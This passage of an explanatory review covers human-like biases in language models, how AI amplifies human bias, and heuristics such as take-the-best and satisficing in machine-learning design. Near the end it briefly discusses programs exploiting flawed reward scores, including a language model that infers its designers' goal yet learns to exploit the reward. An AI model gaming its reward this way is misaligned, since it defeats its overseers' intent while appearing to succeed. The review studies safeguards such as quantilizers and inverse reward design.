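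Post-training still mattered. Itzhak and colleagues report scores before and after post-training for three biases. Both models scored close to zero on these before post-training, and most of the biases became visible only afterwards. The researchers suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that post-training brings out. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text, so the effect attributed to pretraining may not come from the text alone. The same grouping appeared in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are much more alike in size and design. This makes the text a more likely source, although the researchers did not vary the text itself.

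### Copying from reports of human choices

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) used prompts, rather than training, to change what models read about people. They tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, and ran 100 separate sessions for each model in each condition.

In the first experiment, a model read about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. It also read that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, along with three similar choices. It then chose between a lottery that paid 10 of one currency or the other and a guaranteed payment in one of them. When the guaranteed payment was also 10, the report of people's choices swayed the model towards the favoured currency in 37.5% of sessions. When the payment was only 5, half the lottery's value, the figure fell to 17.0%.

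In the second experiment, the reported choices were uninformative. People had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would who thought the currencies equally valuable. The models still favoured Tenits by 0.72 standard deviations, about as much as when the choices were informative (the paper gives 0.61 for that result in one place and 0.82 in another). In every session, GPT-4o's written answer treated the choice of the larger sum as a sign that people preferred that currency.

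The remaining experiments were about loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The models could accept or reject coin tosses that would win them $6 or lose them some amount from $2 upwards. Someone who would risk losing $4 but not $5 has a limit somewhere between the two, so the researchers averaged 6/4 and 6/5 to get 1.35, meaning that this person gives losses about 35% more weight than gains. Before choosing, the models read either a made-up experiment or the abstract of a real review of the research.

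| What the model had read | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,583 people were loss averse | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| 43 people were loss averse | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| 10,583 people favoured gains | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 43 people favoured gains | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Review that found strong loss aversion (1.96) | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| Review that found almost none (1.07) | 1.04 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o scored 1.09 with nothing to read. Reading a review that described loss aversion as a disproportionate response that costs people money raised its score to 1.79. The size of the made-up experiment made almost no difference, though an experiment on 43 people is much weaker evidence than one on 10,583.

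In these cases, the models copied the human behaviour reported to them. Only the reports changed between conditions, and the models' choices changed with them. A person might become loss averse because of the problem itself, for example if they could not pay the rent after a loss. But the coin tosses were the same in every condition, so if some feature of the problem had made the models loss averse, they should have been equally loss averse each time.

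The prompts may have encouraged this. Even in the uninformative version, the models read that people "tend to treat them differently", which hints at a preference that the listed choices do not show. Models given a review were told to answer using only the information in it, which could be read as a request to answer as the people in the studies had. The effect was also easy to weaken. When GPT-4o answered all the lotteries together, the reports influenced it only where the possible gain and loss were equal and copying cost nothing.

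Models picked up biases from being told what people choose, but they don't seem to pick up the bias of a user they talk to. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave eight older models a decision to make after a message from a user who showed one of nine biases. Six of the models became more biased than they were with no message. But a neutral message usually raised their bias even more, and a user with a given bias was no more likely to bring out that bias than any other.

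### Whether newer models still have human biases

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately language models copy people. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to what each participant did next. Newer pretrained models predicted people better than older ones, but post-training made the predictions worse in almost every comparison.

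The effects were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for training on instructions and 0.14 for training in reasoning. They grew with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The largest losses were in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretraining captures human heuristics and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. However, a model that predicts people less well isn't necessarily less biased, because it may have acquired different errors.

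This finding and that of Itzhak and colleagues can both be true, because post-training can bring out a few particular biases while making a model's behaviour as a whole less human. The models Itzhak and colleagues trained were also older and had much lighter post-training than recent ones.

Stereotypes are a separate case, because developers deliberately train models not to express them. Apsel and Jones used a prompt-based version of the word-association test. For example, a model might see a shuffled list of words about careers and families and have to write either "Ben" or "Julia" next to each one. It scores 1 if every career word gets "Ben" and every family word "Julia", 0 if the names are evenly spread, and −1 if the pattern is reversed. They ran 15 such tests on race, gender, religion and health, 50 times each, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

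| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the scores of Claude and GPT by more than two-thirds and had no reliable effect on the other two models. The Claude result is more convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model, whereas for GPT they compared two different models. Reasoning also had no reliable effect on associations with neutral words such as "cause", which suggests that it doesn't weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones think it more likely that reasoning lets some models apply values they learned in post-training, which would include not stereotyping people but nothing about the word "cause". If they are right, these models still have the copied associations but have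 learned when not to express them.

Reasoning seems to help much less with the classic biases of judgement. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models on 30 short management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a plain version and a version with a feature that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number. The score is the shift in a model's answer between the two versions, as a share of the answer scale, and it is positive if the answer shifts in the same direction as people's answers do.

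| Bias | Average shift | How reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Reliable |
| Framing | −0.34 | Reliable |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | Not reliable; negative in all seven models |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | Not reliable; negative in all seven models |
| Escalating a failing commitment | −0.07 | Not reliable; negative in all seven models |
| Availability | −0.04 | Not reliable |

The models showed a human-like bias only in anchoring. In framing, irrelevant wording swayed them as much as it would a biased person, but in the opposite direction. An auditor who checked only for the human error would have missed this. Kraishan hypothesizes that heavy post-training may have overcorrected the bias. The reversal is still evidence against the idea that these models simply imitate people.

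Models that reasoned were no less biased than similar models that did not. They were 0.03 more biased, a difference that could easily be chance. Bias also did not reliably fall as models reasoned for longer, but the range of lengths was limited. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 on average and GPT-5.1 only about 118. An instruction to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five decisions that tested for it, but only by 0.015. With so few decisions, the reduction fell just short of statistical significance. In tests of three older models, *CogBias* found that simple warnings meant to prevent bias greatly reduced how often the models picked whichever option came first, but made judgement biases such as anchoring slightly worse.

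The evidence therefore suggests that copying explains more about pretrained models than about the assistants developers build from them. Anchoring is the main exception, but its presence in assistants does not prove that models copied it, since any system that estimates from context might give some weight to an irrelevant number. Kraishan also tested only five decisions per bias, which is too few to settle much, and developers have released stronger models than the seven in that study.

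### How a small human bias grew in a program

Programs can amplify a bias they learn from people and pass it back. In the main experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people judged 53% of them to be. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

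When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on the correct answers, it was right 96% of the time and almost unbiased. The amplification came from the inconsistency of the human answers. Suppose those answers were random, with a 53% chance of "sad" regardless of the picture. A network that also answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match the human answers 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²), while one that always answered "sad" would match them 53% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours always giving the more common answer, much as training on approval can turn a 60% preference for flattery into constant flattery. When they trained a network on random answers of this kind, it called every group sad. When they instead used correct answers with 3% switched, the bias stayed at 3%.

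Next, 50 new people did the task with the biased network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers also changed, from calling about 50% of the groups sad when they worked alone to calling 61% sad by the last of six rounds with the network.

The researchers ran the same chain with people in place of the network. These people, who had studied the first participants' answers, called 55% of groups sad, which was not reliably different from the first participants. Those who then worked with their answers did not become more biased. The network's answers had been both more biased and labelled as coming from AI. To separate these two differences, the researchers gave false labels to two further sets of participants. One set saw the network's answers but thought they came from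 a person, and the other saw human answers but thought they came from AI. Both reached 55% in the last round, so both the content and the label contributed to the network's effect.

People can also pick up a bias from a program that did not learn it from people. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were drifting to the right. The researchers had written one program to overestimate by about 25 points, and after working with it people overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 at the start. Again they gave their own estimates before seeing the program's, so they were not just repeating its answers. An accurate program reduced their errors from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

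The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. In the United States, about 44% of financial managers are men, and not all of those are white. People in the experiment chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager. They then looked at some of the generated pictures for a second and a half at a time and chose again. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell from 28% to 27%.

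Glickman and Sharot call this process a feedback loop, but they followed it only from people to a network and then to other people. To complete the loop, they would have had to train a second network on those people's newly biased answers and check whether it was more extreme than the first. They also measured people's judgements only during or soon after contact with the program, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts.

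### Errors that remain after the program is gone

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making a program's errors when they go back to working alone. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Half learned that a sample with more dark cells was diseased, and the other half learned the opposite rule. Some also saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. These were right about most samples but always wrong about those with 40% of one colour and 60% of the other.

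In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the recommendations misjudged an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. Almost nobody misjudged the other samples. The next two experiments, with 199 and 197 people, removed or introduced the recommendations halfway through. The table gives the share of the misleading kind of sample that each group misjudged.

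| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then alone (second experiment) | 35% | 18% |
| Alone throughout (second experiment) | 6% | 5% |
| AI, then alone (third experiment) | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then AI (third experiment) | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its error after it was gone. In the third experiment they made it almost as often as before, even though they were told on screen that the AI was off. They also tended to make the error on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never advised them on. People who had first practised alone, and had been getting 93% of these samples right, still began to follow the AI's mistakes as soon as it appeared.

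Some of this may be slow readjustment rather than a learned rule. People who had stopped looking closely at the samples would need time to start again, and in the second experiment participants' errors fell by half. But inattention alone would not explain why they sorted the evenly split samples in the direction of the AI's error. None of the participants were working doctors, the second phase followed directly after the first, and nothing depended on the diagnosis. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions shifted unintentionally after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions. This suggests that experts can be affected too, though a single case study is limited evidence.

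Noticing mistakes was not enough to prevent the effect. In the third experiment, 81% of participants reported spotting errors in the AI's recommendations, but many relied on it anyway. They may have noticed that it was sometimes wrong without working out which samples it got wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that telling people the AI could be wrong does reduce how much of its bias they acquire.

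## What research on human heuristics offers machine-learning design

Some psychologists argue that certain biases help people judge well from little information. If they are right, engineers might want to build these biases into programs, even though copying a human bias usually makes a program worse. *Why we need biased AI* proposes this for programs that face uncertain and changing conditions. The paper gives no technical details, and it predicts little benefit where the problem is stable and computing power is plentiful.

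### How a wrong assumption can improve an estimate

Suppose a fertiliser adds 0.2 tonnes to a field's yield on average, but the effect varies between fields with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. One farmer assumes that the fertiliser does nothing. This estimate is off by 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04. Another farmer tries the fertiliser on five fields and averages the results. Over many such trials this estimate would be right on average, but a single trial can be far off, and its squared error averages 1/5, or 0.20. The first farmer's estimate is therefore more accurate on average, even though it uses no evidence. With n fields, the second farmer's average squared error is 1/n, so the two methods are equally accurate at 25 fields, and the trial is more accurate with more than 25.

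The general rule is the split of error into bias, variance and noise mentioned earlier. To derive it, let a new result be y = μ + ε, where μ is the true average and ε is noise that averages zero. A learner's prediction ŷ depends on the sample it happened to get, and over many samples it averages m. Then

ŷ − y = (m − μ) + (ŷ − m) − ε

Squaring this gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average zero, because ŷ − m and ε both average zero and the new noise has nothing to do with the old sample. That leaves

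E[(ŷ − y)²] = (m − μ)² + E[(ŷ − m)²] + E[ε²]

which is bias² + variance + noise. The first farmer's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. If they predict the result in one new field, the noise adds 1 to both, for totals of 1.04 and 1.20.

A third farmer could multiply the trial's average by a weight w between 0 and 1. The squared error, excluding noise, is then 0.04(1 − w)² + w²/n. The best weight is 1/6 for five fields, 1/2 for 25 and 4/5 for 100.

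| Fields in the trial | Always guess zero | Trust the average | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The compromise always has the smaller error here, but only because the farmer knows roughly how large the effect is. If the fertiliser really added 1 tonne, then with five fields a weight of 1/6 would give an error of about 0.70, while the plain average would still give 0.20.

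This sum also applies only to squared error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if every mistake counts the same, however large, bias and variance multiply instead of adding. Many comparisons of heuristics and statistical methods count right and wrong choices, so the formula explains their results only loosely.

### Judging by a single clue

Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996, is a rule for deciding which of two options scores higher on some measure. A person using it checks clues, called cues, one at a time, starting with the most reliable. As soon as a cue favours one option, they choose it and stop. If no cue favours either, they guess. A cue's reliability, called its validity, is the share of past comparisons it got right, excluding those where it favoured neither option.

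The table shows five football matches between a team A and a team B. The pattern comes from a table in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018), although that table does not name the cues.

| Match | Higher in the league | More recent goals | Playing at home | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | Neither | B |
| 2 | B | A | A | B |
| 3 | B | Equal | Neither | A |
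| 4 | A | A | A | A |
| 5 | A | A | B | A |
| Validity | 4/5 | 3/4 | 1/3 | |

Suppose in the next match A is higher in the league, but B has scored more goals and is playing at home. Take-the-best picks A, because it checks league position first and decides on the first cue that differs between the teams. Another heuristic, tallying, counts the cues favoring each team and picks B by two to one. Linear regression would give every cue a weight and add up the weighted cues. It estimates the weights together, so it can account for how teams high in the league also tend to score a lot, which both heuristics ignore.

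The example also shows how a small sample misleads. The home team won only one match out of three, so a learner with no other knowledge would bet against it.

In 1999 Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared such methods on 20 real data sets, covering subjects from house prices to fish fertility. Each method learned from some comparisons and then predicted others. Take-the-best got 71% of the new comparisons right, tallying 69% and regression 68%. The differences were small, and the researchers had reduced each cue to "above" or "below" the median, which removed detail that regression could have used. Even so, regression used more information than take-the-best and did no better. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, conclude more generally that using less information, computation and time can make people more accurate.

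Critics replied that the heuristics had been compared with weak methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when Chater, Oaksford and colleagues added standard machine-learning algorithms to the comparison in 2003, these did just as well as take-the-best. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) read the same evidence more favourably, pointing out that take-the-best nearly always beat decision-tree methods when the learning sample was small, and that Chater's team saw a similar pattern with other algorithms, including a neural network.

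Both readings are consistent with results that depend on sample size. When Parpart and colleagues reanalysed the data on house prices, take-the-best did better than regression after 20 training comparisons but worse after 100. The rule is also less simple than it looks. People using it look up fewer than three cues on average, but someone first has to work out the validity of every cue and rank them.

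### Forecasting flu from last week's figure

Google built Flu Trends to replace slow official statistics with a large amount of data. It used searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, a figure that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes about a week late. Google's engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries, then raised the number to about 160 after the program missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak. The new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks up to September 2013. According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, they were more than double the CDC's figure in February 2013. Google closed the service in 2015.

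In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses a single observation. The rule predicts that this week's share of doctor visits for flu-like illness will equal the last share the CDC reported. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. Those errors were calculated with figures the CDC had since revised. With the figures as first published, which forecasters would have had at the time, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google Flu Trends.

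According to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, Google's program underestimated a summer outbreak because it had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter. They also note that news reports made healthy people search for flu out of curiosity. The last-week rule avoids both problems because it doesn't use data from past seasons or searches.

These reasons have more to do with fresh data than with simplicity. Another very simple rule, which predicts the same figure as a year earlier, had an error of 0.73. A regression that adjusted last week's figure with two extra parameters did about as well as the rule of repeating that figure unchanged. The economist Jennifer Castle asks in the subtitle of *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* whether the answer is simplicity or adaptability, and the evidence favours adaptability. The methods also used different data, since the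 last-week rule used official reports and Google's original formula used searches.

In a commentary with the same title, Ben Taieb and Taylor object that a single series of figures and so few competitors cannot support a general conclusion. In *Accurate regional influenza epidemics tracking using Internet search data*, Ning, Yang and Kou (2019) built a stronger competitor, ARGO2, which combines searches with official reports. The table gives average errors, in percentage points, across ten regions of the United States.

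| Method | 2009–2015 | 2017–18 flu season |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.521 | Closed |
| Last week's figure | 0.271 | 0.519 |
| ARGO2 | 0.229 | 0.344 |

The last column is the fairest test, because Ning and colleagues stopped changing their method in December 2016. So a complex model can beat the last-week rule, although most entries in the CDC's 2015–16 forecasting challenge did not. ARGO2 resembles the rule in that it learns only from the latest two years and drops search terms that carry little information.

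Simple rules have done well elsewhere too. Managers at an airline and a clothing firm assumed that a customer who had bought nothing for nine months would not return. Katsikopoulos and colleagues report that this rule misclassified 23% of the airline's customers and 17% of the clothing firm's, while a standard statistical model misclassified 27% and 25%. At an online music shop, the rule and the model were equally accurate. In a later study of 60 data sets, rules of this type beat random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) call the general approach "psychological AI", meaning using insights into human decisions to make computers smarter.

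### Giving information less weight instead of none

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics sometimes beat regression but deny that ignoring information is the best way to do it. Their argument starts from ridge regression, a standard machine-learning method that chooses the cue weights to minimize

(squared error on the training cases) + θ × (sum of the squared weights)

When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero, which has the same effect as starting with a stronger belief that they are small. Bayesian statisticians call this starting belief a prior. In the fertiliser example, the farmer who always guesses zero has an infinitely strong prior, and the farmer who trusts the average has none.

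Parpart and colleagues also assume that the learner knows in advance whether each cue helps or hurts, for example that playing at home helps. They prove that as θ grows without limit, all the weights shrink towards zero but become equal relative to one another. Only relative weights matter in a choice between two options, so the learner ends up tallying, or simply counting cues. A different prior, which assumes that the cues do not overlap, leads to take-the-best in the same way.

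They then tried priors of many strengths on the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, with training samples of 10, 20 and 115 comparisons. A prior of intermediate strength did best on every data set, just as the compromise did for the farmers. When the directions of the cues were known, even ordinary regression did better than tallying. So tallying may have done well earlier partly because regression got some directions wrong, as a learner would with home advantage in the football table.

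If this is right, heuristics succeed because they happen to resemble good priors, not because they are simple. The proof is convincing, but the researchers found the best strength for the prior by looking at performance on the test cases, whereas a real learner has to choose it beforehand. Engineers usually do this by setting some training cases aside, which leaves few to learn from when there are only ten. A fixed rule may then be a reasonable choice. Parpart and colleagues also allow that the brain may use heuristics because the better methods are too hard to compute.

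Psychology can suggest which priors suit the world. Engineers did not need it to learn to give their data less than full weight, since statisticians proposed ridge regression in 1970. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes a prior drawn from human reasoning that researchers have built. People who learn that P implies Q tend to assume that Q also implies P, and that without P there will be no Q. Both inferences are logically invalid, but Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa put these tendencies into a simple spam filter, and it did better than leading alternatives when the training set was small and skewed. Researchers have since added them to neural networks for other tasks.

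### Larger models and larger data sets

Ben Taieb and Taylor point out that modern neural networks can fit every training case exactly and still predict new cases well. In one version of this, which researchers call "double descent", a model's error on new cases falls as the model grows, rises around the size at which it can just fit all the training cases, and then falls again. The standard advice used to be that a model with too many adjustable weights would overfit.

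This contradicts the assumption that variance must keep rising as a model grows. The split of error into bias, variance and noise still holds for any learner, because it follows from algebra. When many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, the result depends on which of them training tends to find, so inductive bias still matters in a very large network.

Large models also seldom learn a task from scratch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a teenager learning to drive does not need to crash into thousands of utility poles, because they learned about solid objects in childhood. The competitors in the take-the-best contests had no such background and learned everything from a few dozen comparisons. A language model asked which of two houses costs more has already been trained on a great deal of text about houses. Take-the-best's advantage on small samples is therefore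 weak evidence about models with extensive pretraining.

In forecasting, too, more data makes more complex models workable. Ben Taieb and Taylor describe "global" models, which get more data by learning from many related series at once, such as flu figures from different regions. Top entries in a large forecasting competition used them. More data helps less when the world has changed since it was collected. The preference for recent evidence is probably the part of the heuristics research that holds up best, and a complex model can include it, as ARGO2 does.

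### Paying for information

Ignoring information can also make sense because using it takes time and effort. The statistician Leonard Savage observed that, according to standard decision theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π should calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, build a theory of human thought on this point. They propose that people's methods of thinking make the best use of limited time and mental capacity. In its simplest form, the theory ranks each way of deciding by

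expected value of the resulting choice − cost of the thinking

Suppose a quick method scores 10 points and a thorough one scores 12, but we deduct 1 point for the effort of the quick method and 4 for the thorough one. The quick method is then better, by 9 points to 8. If thinking took no effort, the thorough method would be better. Unlike in the fertiliser case, where trusting the extra evidence made the estimate worse, more evidence would improve the choice here, but not by enough to justify the extra effort.

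The central idea came from AI researchers, who in the 1980s and 1990s called a program "bounded-optimal" if no other program that the same machine could run would do better. The idea may be easier to apply to machines than to people, because an engineer can measure how much time and electricity a calculation takes. A psychologist has to estimate the time and effort a thought takes, and almost any behaviour can look optimal under the right assumptions about them.

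Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, used machine learning to find good heuristics. Their task offers six gambles, each with four possible outcomes. The player knows how likely each outcome is but has to pay to uncover each of the 24 payoffs. The researchers treated thinking as a series of choices between uncovering another payoff, which updates the program's estimates, and stopping to take the gamble that looks best. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then searched for the most profitable policy in 50 versions of the task, which differed in their stakes, fees and how probability was spread across the outcomes.

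The program rediscovered take-the-best, which in this task means looking only at the payoffs for the likeliest outcome. It also rediscovered the thorough method of checking nearly everything. Two of its strategies were new to the researchers:

- **Stop early.** Look only at the payoffs for the likeliest outcome, and stop at the first gamble that pays enough.
- **Check the favourites.** Look at payoffs for the likeliest outcome, then at the second-likeliest outcome for the most promising gambles.

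Krueger and colleagues gave the same 50 versions to 2,368 people, who between them used all four strategies. People adjusted their strategies to the conditions in much the same way as the program, but they generally bought too little information. Some chose at random without looking at any information, which the program never did.

This is good evidence that a machine can discover useful shortcuts that psychologists had missed. However, the task is small, and every piece of information has a stated price. The same trade-off applies to how long a reasoning model should work on a question, but there are far more possible steps, and the benefit of the next one is usually unknown.

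### When confirmation bias helps a group

Confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports one's view, sounds like an unlikely thing to build into a machine. Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, simulated groups of learners in which it often helped. In each round every agent chooses one of two options and wins or loses a point. It also sees what everybody else chose and won. The agent keeps an estimate of each option's value and updates it by

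new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

where α is the learning rate. An unbiased agent uses 0.10 for everything. A biased one uses 0.15 for results that support its latest choice (a win from the option it chose, or somebody else's loss from the other option) and 0.05 for results that count against it. The agents see the results of several others at once, so each update averages over the group.

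Suppose the options win 90% and 70% of the time, so their true average payoffs are 0.8 and 0.4. The agents choose partly at random, and their chance of picking the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−4d)), where d is the gap between their estimates of the two payoffs. An agent whose estimates are exactly right has a gap of 0.4 and picks the better option only 83% of the time.

Confirmation bias changes the gap. If an option wins with probability p, and an agent gives weight a to its wins and b to its losses, the estimate settles near

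(a × p − b × (1 − p)) / (a × p + b × (1 − p))

The table applies this to agents that keep choosing the same option while watching others try the alternative.

| Agent | Estimate for the better option | Estimate for the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Biased, keeps choosing the better option | 0.93 | −0.13 |
| Biased, keeps choosing the worse option | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the bias has exaggerated a correct preference, and the agent would now pick the better option more than 98% of the time. In the third row, the bias has entrenched a preference for the worse option.

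In the full simulations, agents with this moderate bias earned more than unbiased ones in nearly all conditions. The exceptions were lone agents when the options won 60% and 40% of the time, and groups of fewer than four when both options usually won. Agents in those small groups seldom lose with the worse option, and few others are there to show them that the alternative is better.

A stronger bias did more harm. With the 90% and 70% options, pairs of unbiased agents ended up with an 85% chance of choosing the better option. When agents counted supporting evidence nine times as much as opposing evidence, this fell to 69%, and one agent in a pair often settled on a good strategy while the other settled on a poor one. In groups of five, the chance was 84% with no bias, 95% with the moderate bias and 87% with the strong one.

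Bergerot and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could see everyone's results, which is unrealistic in a large group, and faced only two options whose odds never changed. They expect the bias to be a disadvantage when conditions change, because it makes agents slow to give up a favourite, but they did not test this.

The benefit also depends on the fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices. The unbiased agents had roughly correct beliefs and lost points mainly because of this randomness. Instead of adding the bias, an engineer could reduce the randomness as evidence builds up, which would leave the beliefs accurate. These simulations may therefore do more to explain why the bias helps a noisy human decision maker than to justify adding it to a machine.

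### Accepting a plan that is good enough

All of these proposals concern how a learner with the right goal uses evidence. Simon's satisficing can also help when the goal is slightly wrong, because a learner that stops at the first option to reach a set aspiration level is less likely to exploit flaws in its measure than a maximizer is.

Suppose a program can choose among 1,000 plans, each with a score. For 990 of them, the score equals the plan's true value, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The other ten exploit a flaw in the scoring, so they score 1,000 but have no value. A maximizer always picks one of these ten. A satisficer that looks at plans in random order and takes the first one scoring 80 or more is equally likely to pick any of 198 accurately scored plans and the ten flawed ones. It picks a flawed plan about 5% of the time, and the true value of its choices averages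 86.

This protection depends on the aspiration level and the order of the search. If the program requires a score above 100, only the flawed plans qualify. Even if the level is 80, a search that goes straight to the highest scores will find the flawed plans first.

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a version called a quantilizer, which guarantees a limit on the chance of harm. It starts from a collection of mostly safe plans, such as things people already do, and picks one at random from the top-scoring fraction q. If 1% of the collection is harmful and q is 20%, the chance of picking a harmful plan is at most 1% divided by 20%, or 5%. A smaller q leads to higher-scoring choices but also raises this limit.

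These results are theoretical, and they require a collection of plans that is safe from the start. Developers of language models already use a looser form of the same restraint when they penalize a model during post-training for moving far from its earlier behaviour. This penalty is used on full-scale models, but nothing guarantees that the earlier behaviour was safe. Stopping optimization early, as discussed above, is a similar restraint.

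### Treating a reward as evidence about the goal

Satisficing limits the damage from a badly specified reward but doesn't correct the reward. People often correct badly specified instructions themselves. A human assistant told to book the cheapest flight will usually ask before booking one with a 20-hour stopover, because they treat the instruction as only a clue to what the traveller wants.

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives a program a similar attitude. The program assumes that its designers chose a reward that produced good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. It then asks which true goals would have led them to write that reward, using Bayes' rule:

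P(goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose designers reward a robot for reaching a target quickly and don't mention lava. Before reading the reward, the robot assigns a 50% chance that the designers consider lava harmless and a 50% chance that crossing it would lose them 10 points. Going around would lose 2 points.

If the designers considered only maps without lava, they would have written the same reward whether or not lava was harmful, so its omission from the reward leaves the chance that it is harmful at 50%. Crossing the lava has an expected loss of 5 points, so the robot goes around.

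If there was lava on the maps, the designers' failure to mention it is evidence that they thought it harmless. Designers who thought lava harmful would probably have noticed the robot walking into it. Suppose they would have forgotten to mention it only 10% of the time, while designers who thought it harmless would never have mentioned it. The chance that lava is harmful then falls from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. Crossing now has an expected loss of 0.9 points, so the robot takes the short route.

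Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small simulated maps in which lava appeared only after the designers had written the reward. Their agent planned cautiously when the designers' intent was unclear, and it avoided lava more often than an agent that optimized the reward as written. The method addresses the problem directly because the agent no longer treats whatever the reward omits as acceptable.

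The method needs a list of the things designers might care about and a model of how they make mistakes. An engineer can supply both for a small map. But nearly everything in an open setting is new in some respect, so a program that avoids whatever its designers did not mention may do nothing useful.

A language model could help with the list, since it was trained on a great deal of text about what people value. But the loophole experiments showed that identifying what people want is not enough. A language model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning may infer the designers' goal correctly and still learn to exploit the reward, whereas an agent using inverse reward design is programmed to pursue the goal it infers.

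## What machine learning reveals about human judgement

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas since the 1950s. With larger data sets and programs that can use them, researchers can now ask which of an expert's decisions go wrong and why. They also learn about people by training programs to predict experts' decisions, and by showing people programs trained on those people's own decisions.

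### Bail decisions in New York

After an arrest in New York City, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial, based on a prediction of whether the defendant would come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a program to make this prediction from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

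The records show outcomes only for defendants who were released, which is known as the selective labels problem. The researchers dealt with this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, who see similar defendants because chance largely determines which judge hears a case.

Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss court. The program starts with the lenient judge's 900 and picks 100 of them to jail, so that it releases as many people as the strict judge. Because all 900 were released, the records show which of them missed court. If the program's 100 include 50 who missed court, only 85 of the remaining 800 did. By jailing 100 more people than the lenient judge, the strict judge prevented 23 missed court dates, while the program would have prevented 50.

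This method cannot show what would happen if the program released somebody whom even the lenient judge jailed. To estimate the full benefit, Kleinberg and colleagues had to look at similar defendants who went free and infer how the jailed ones would have behaved. In that simulation, the program could reduce crime (mainly missing court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures rest on more assumptions than the comparison of lenient and strict judges does.

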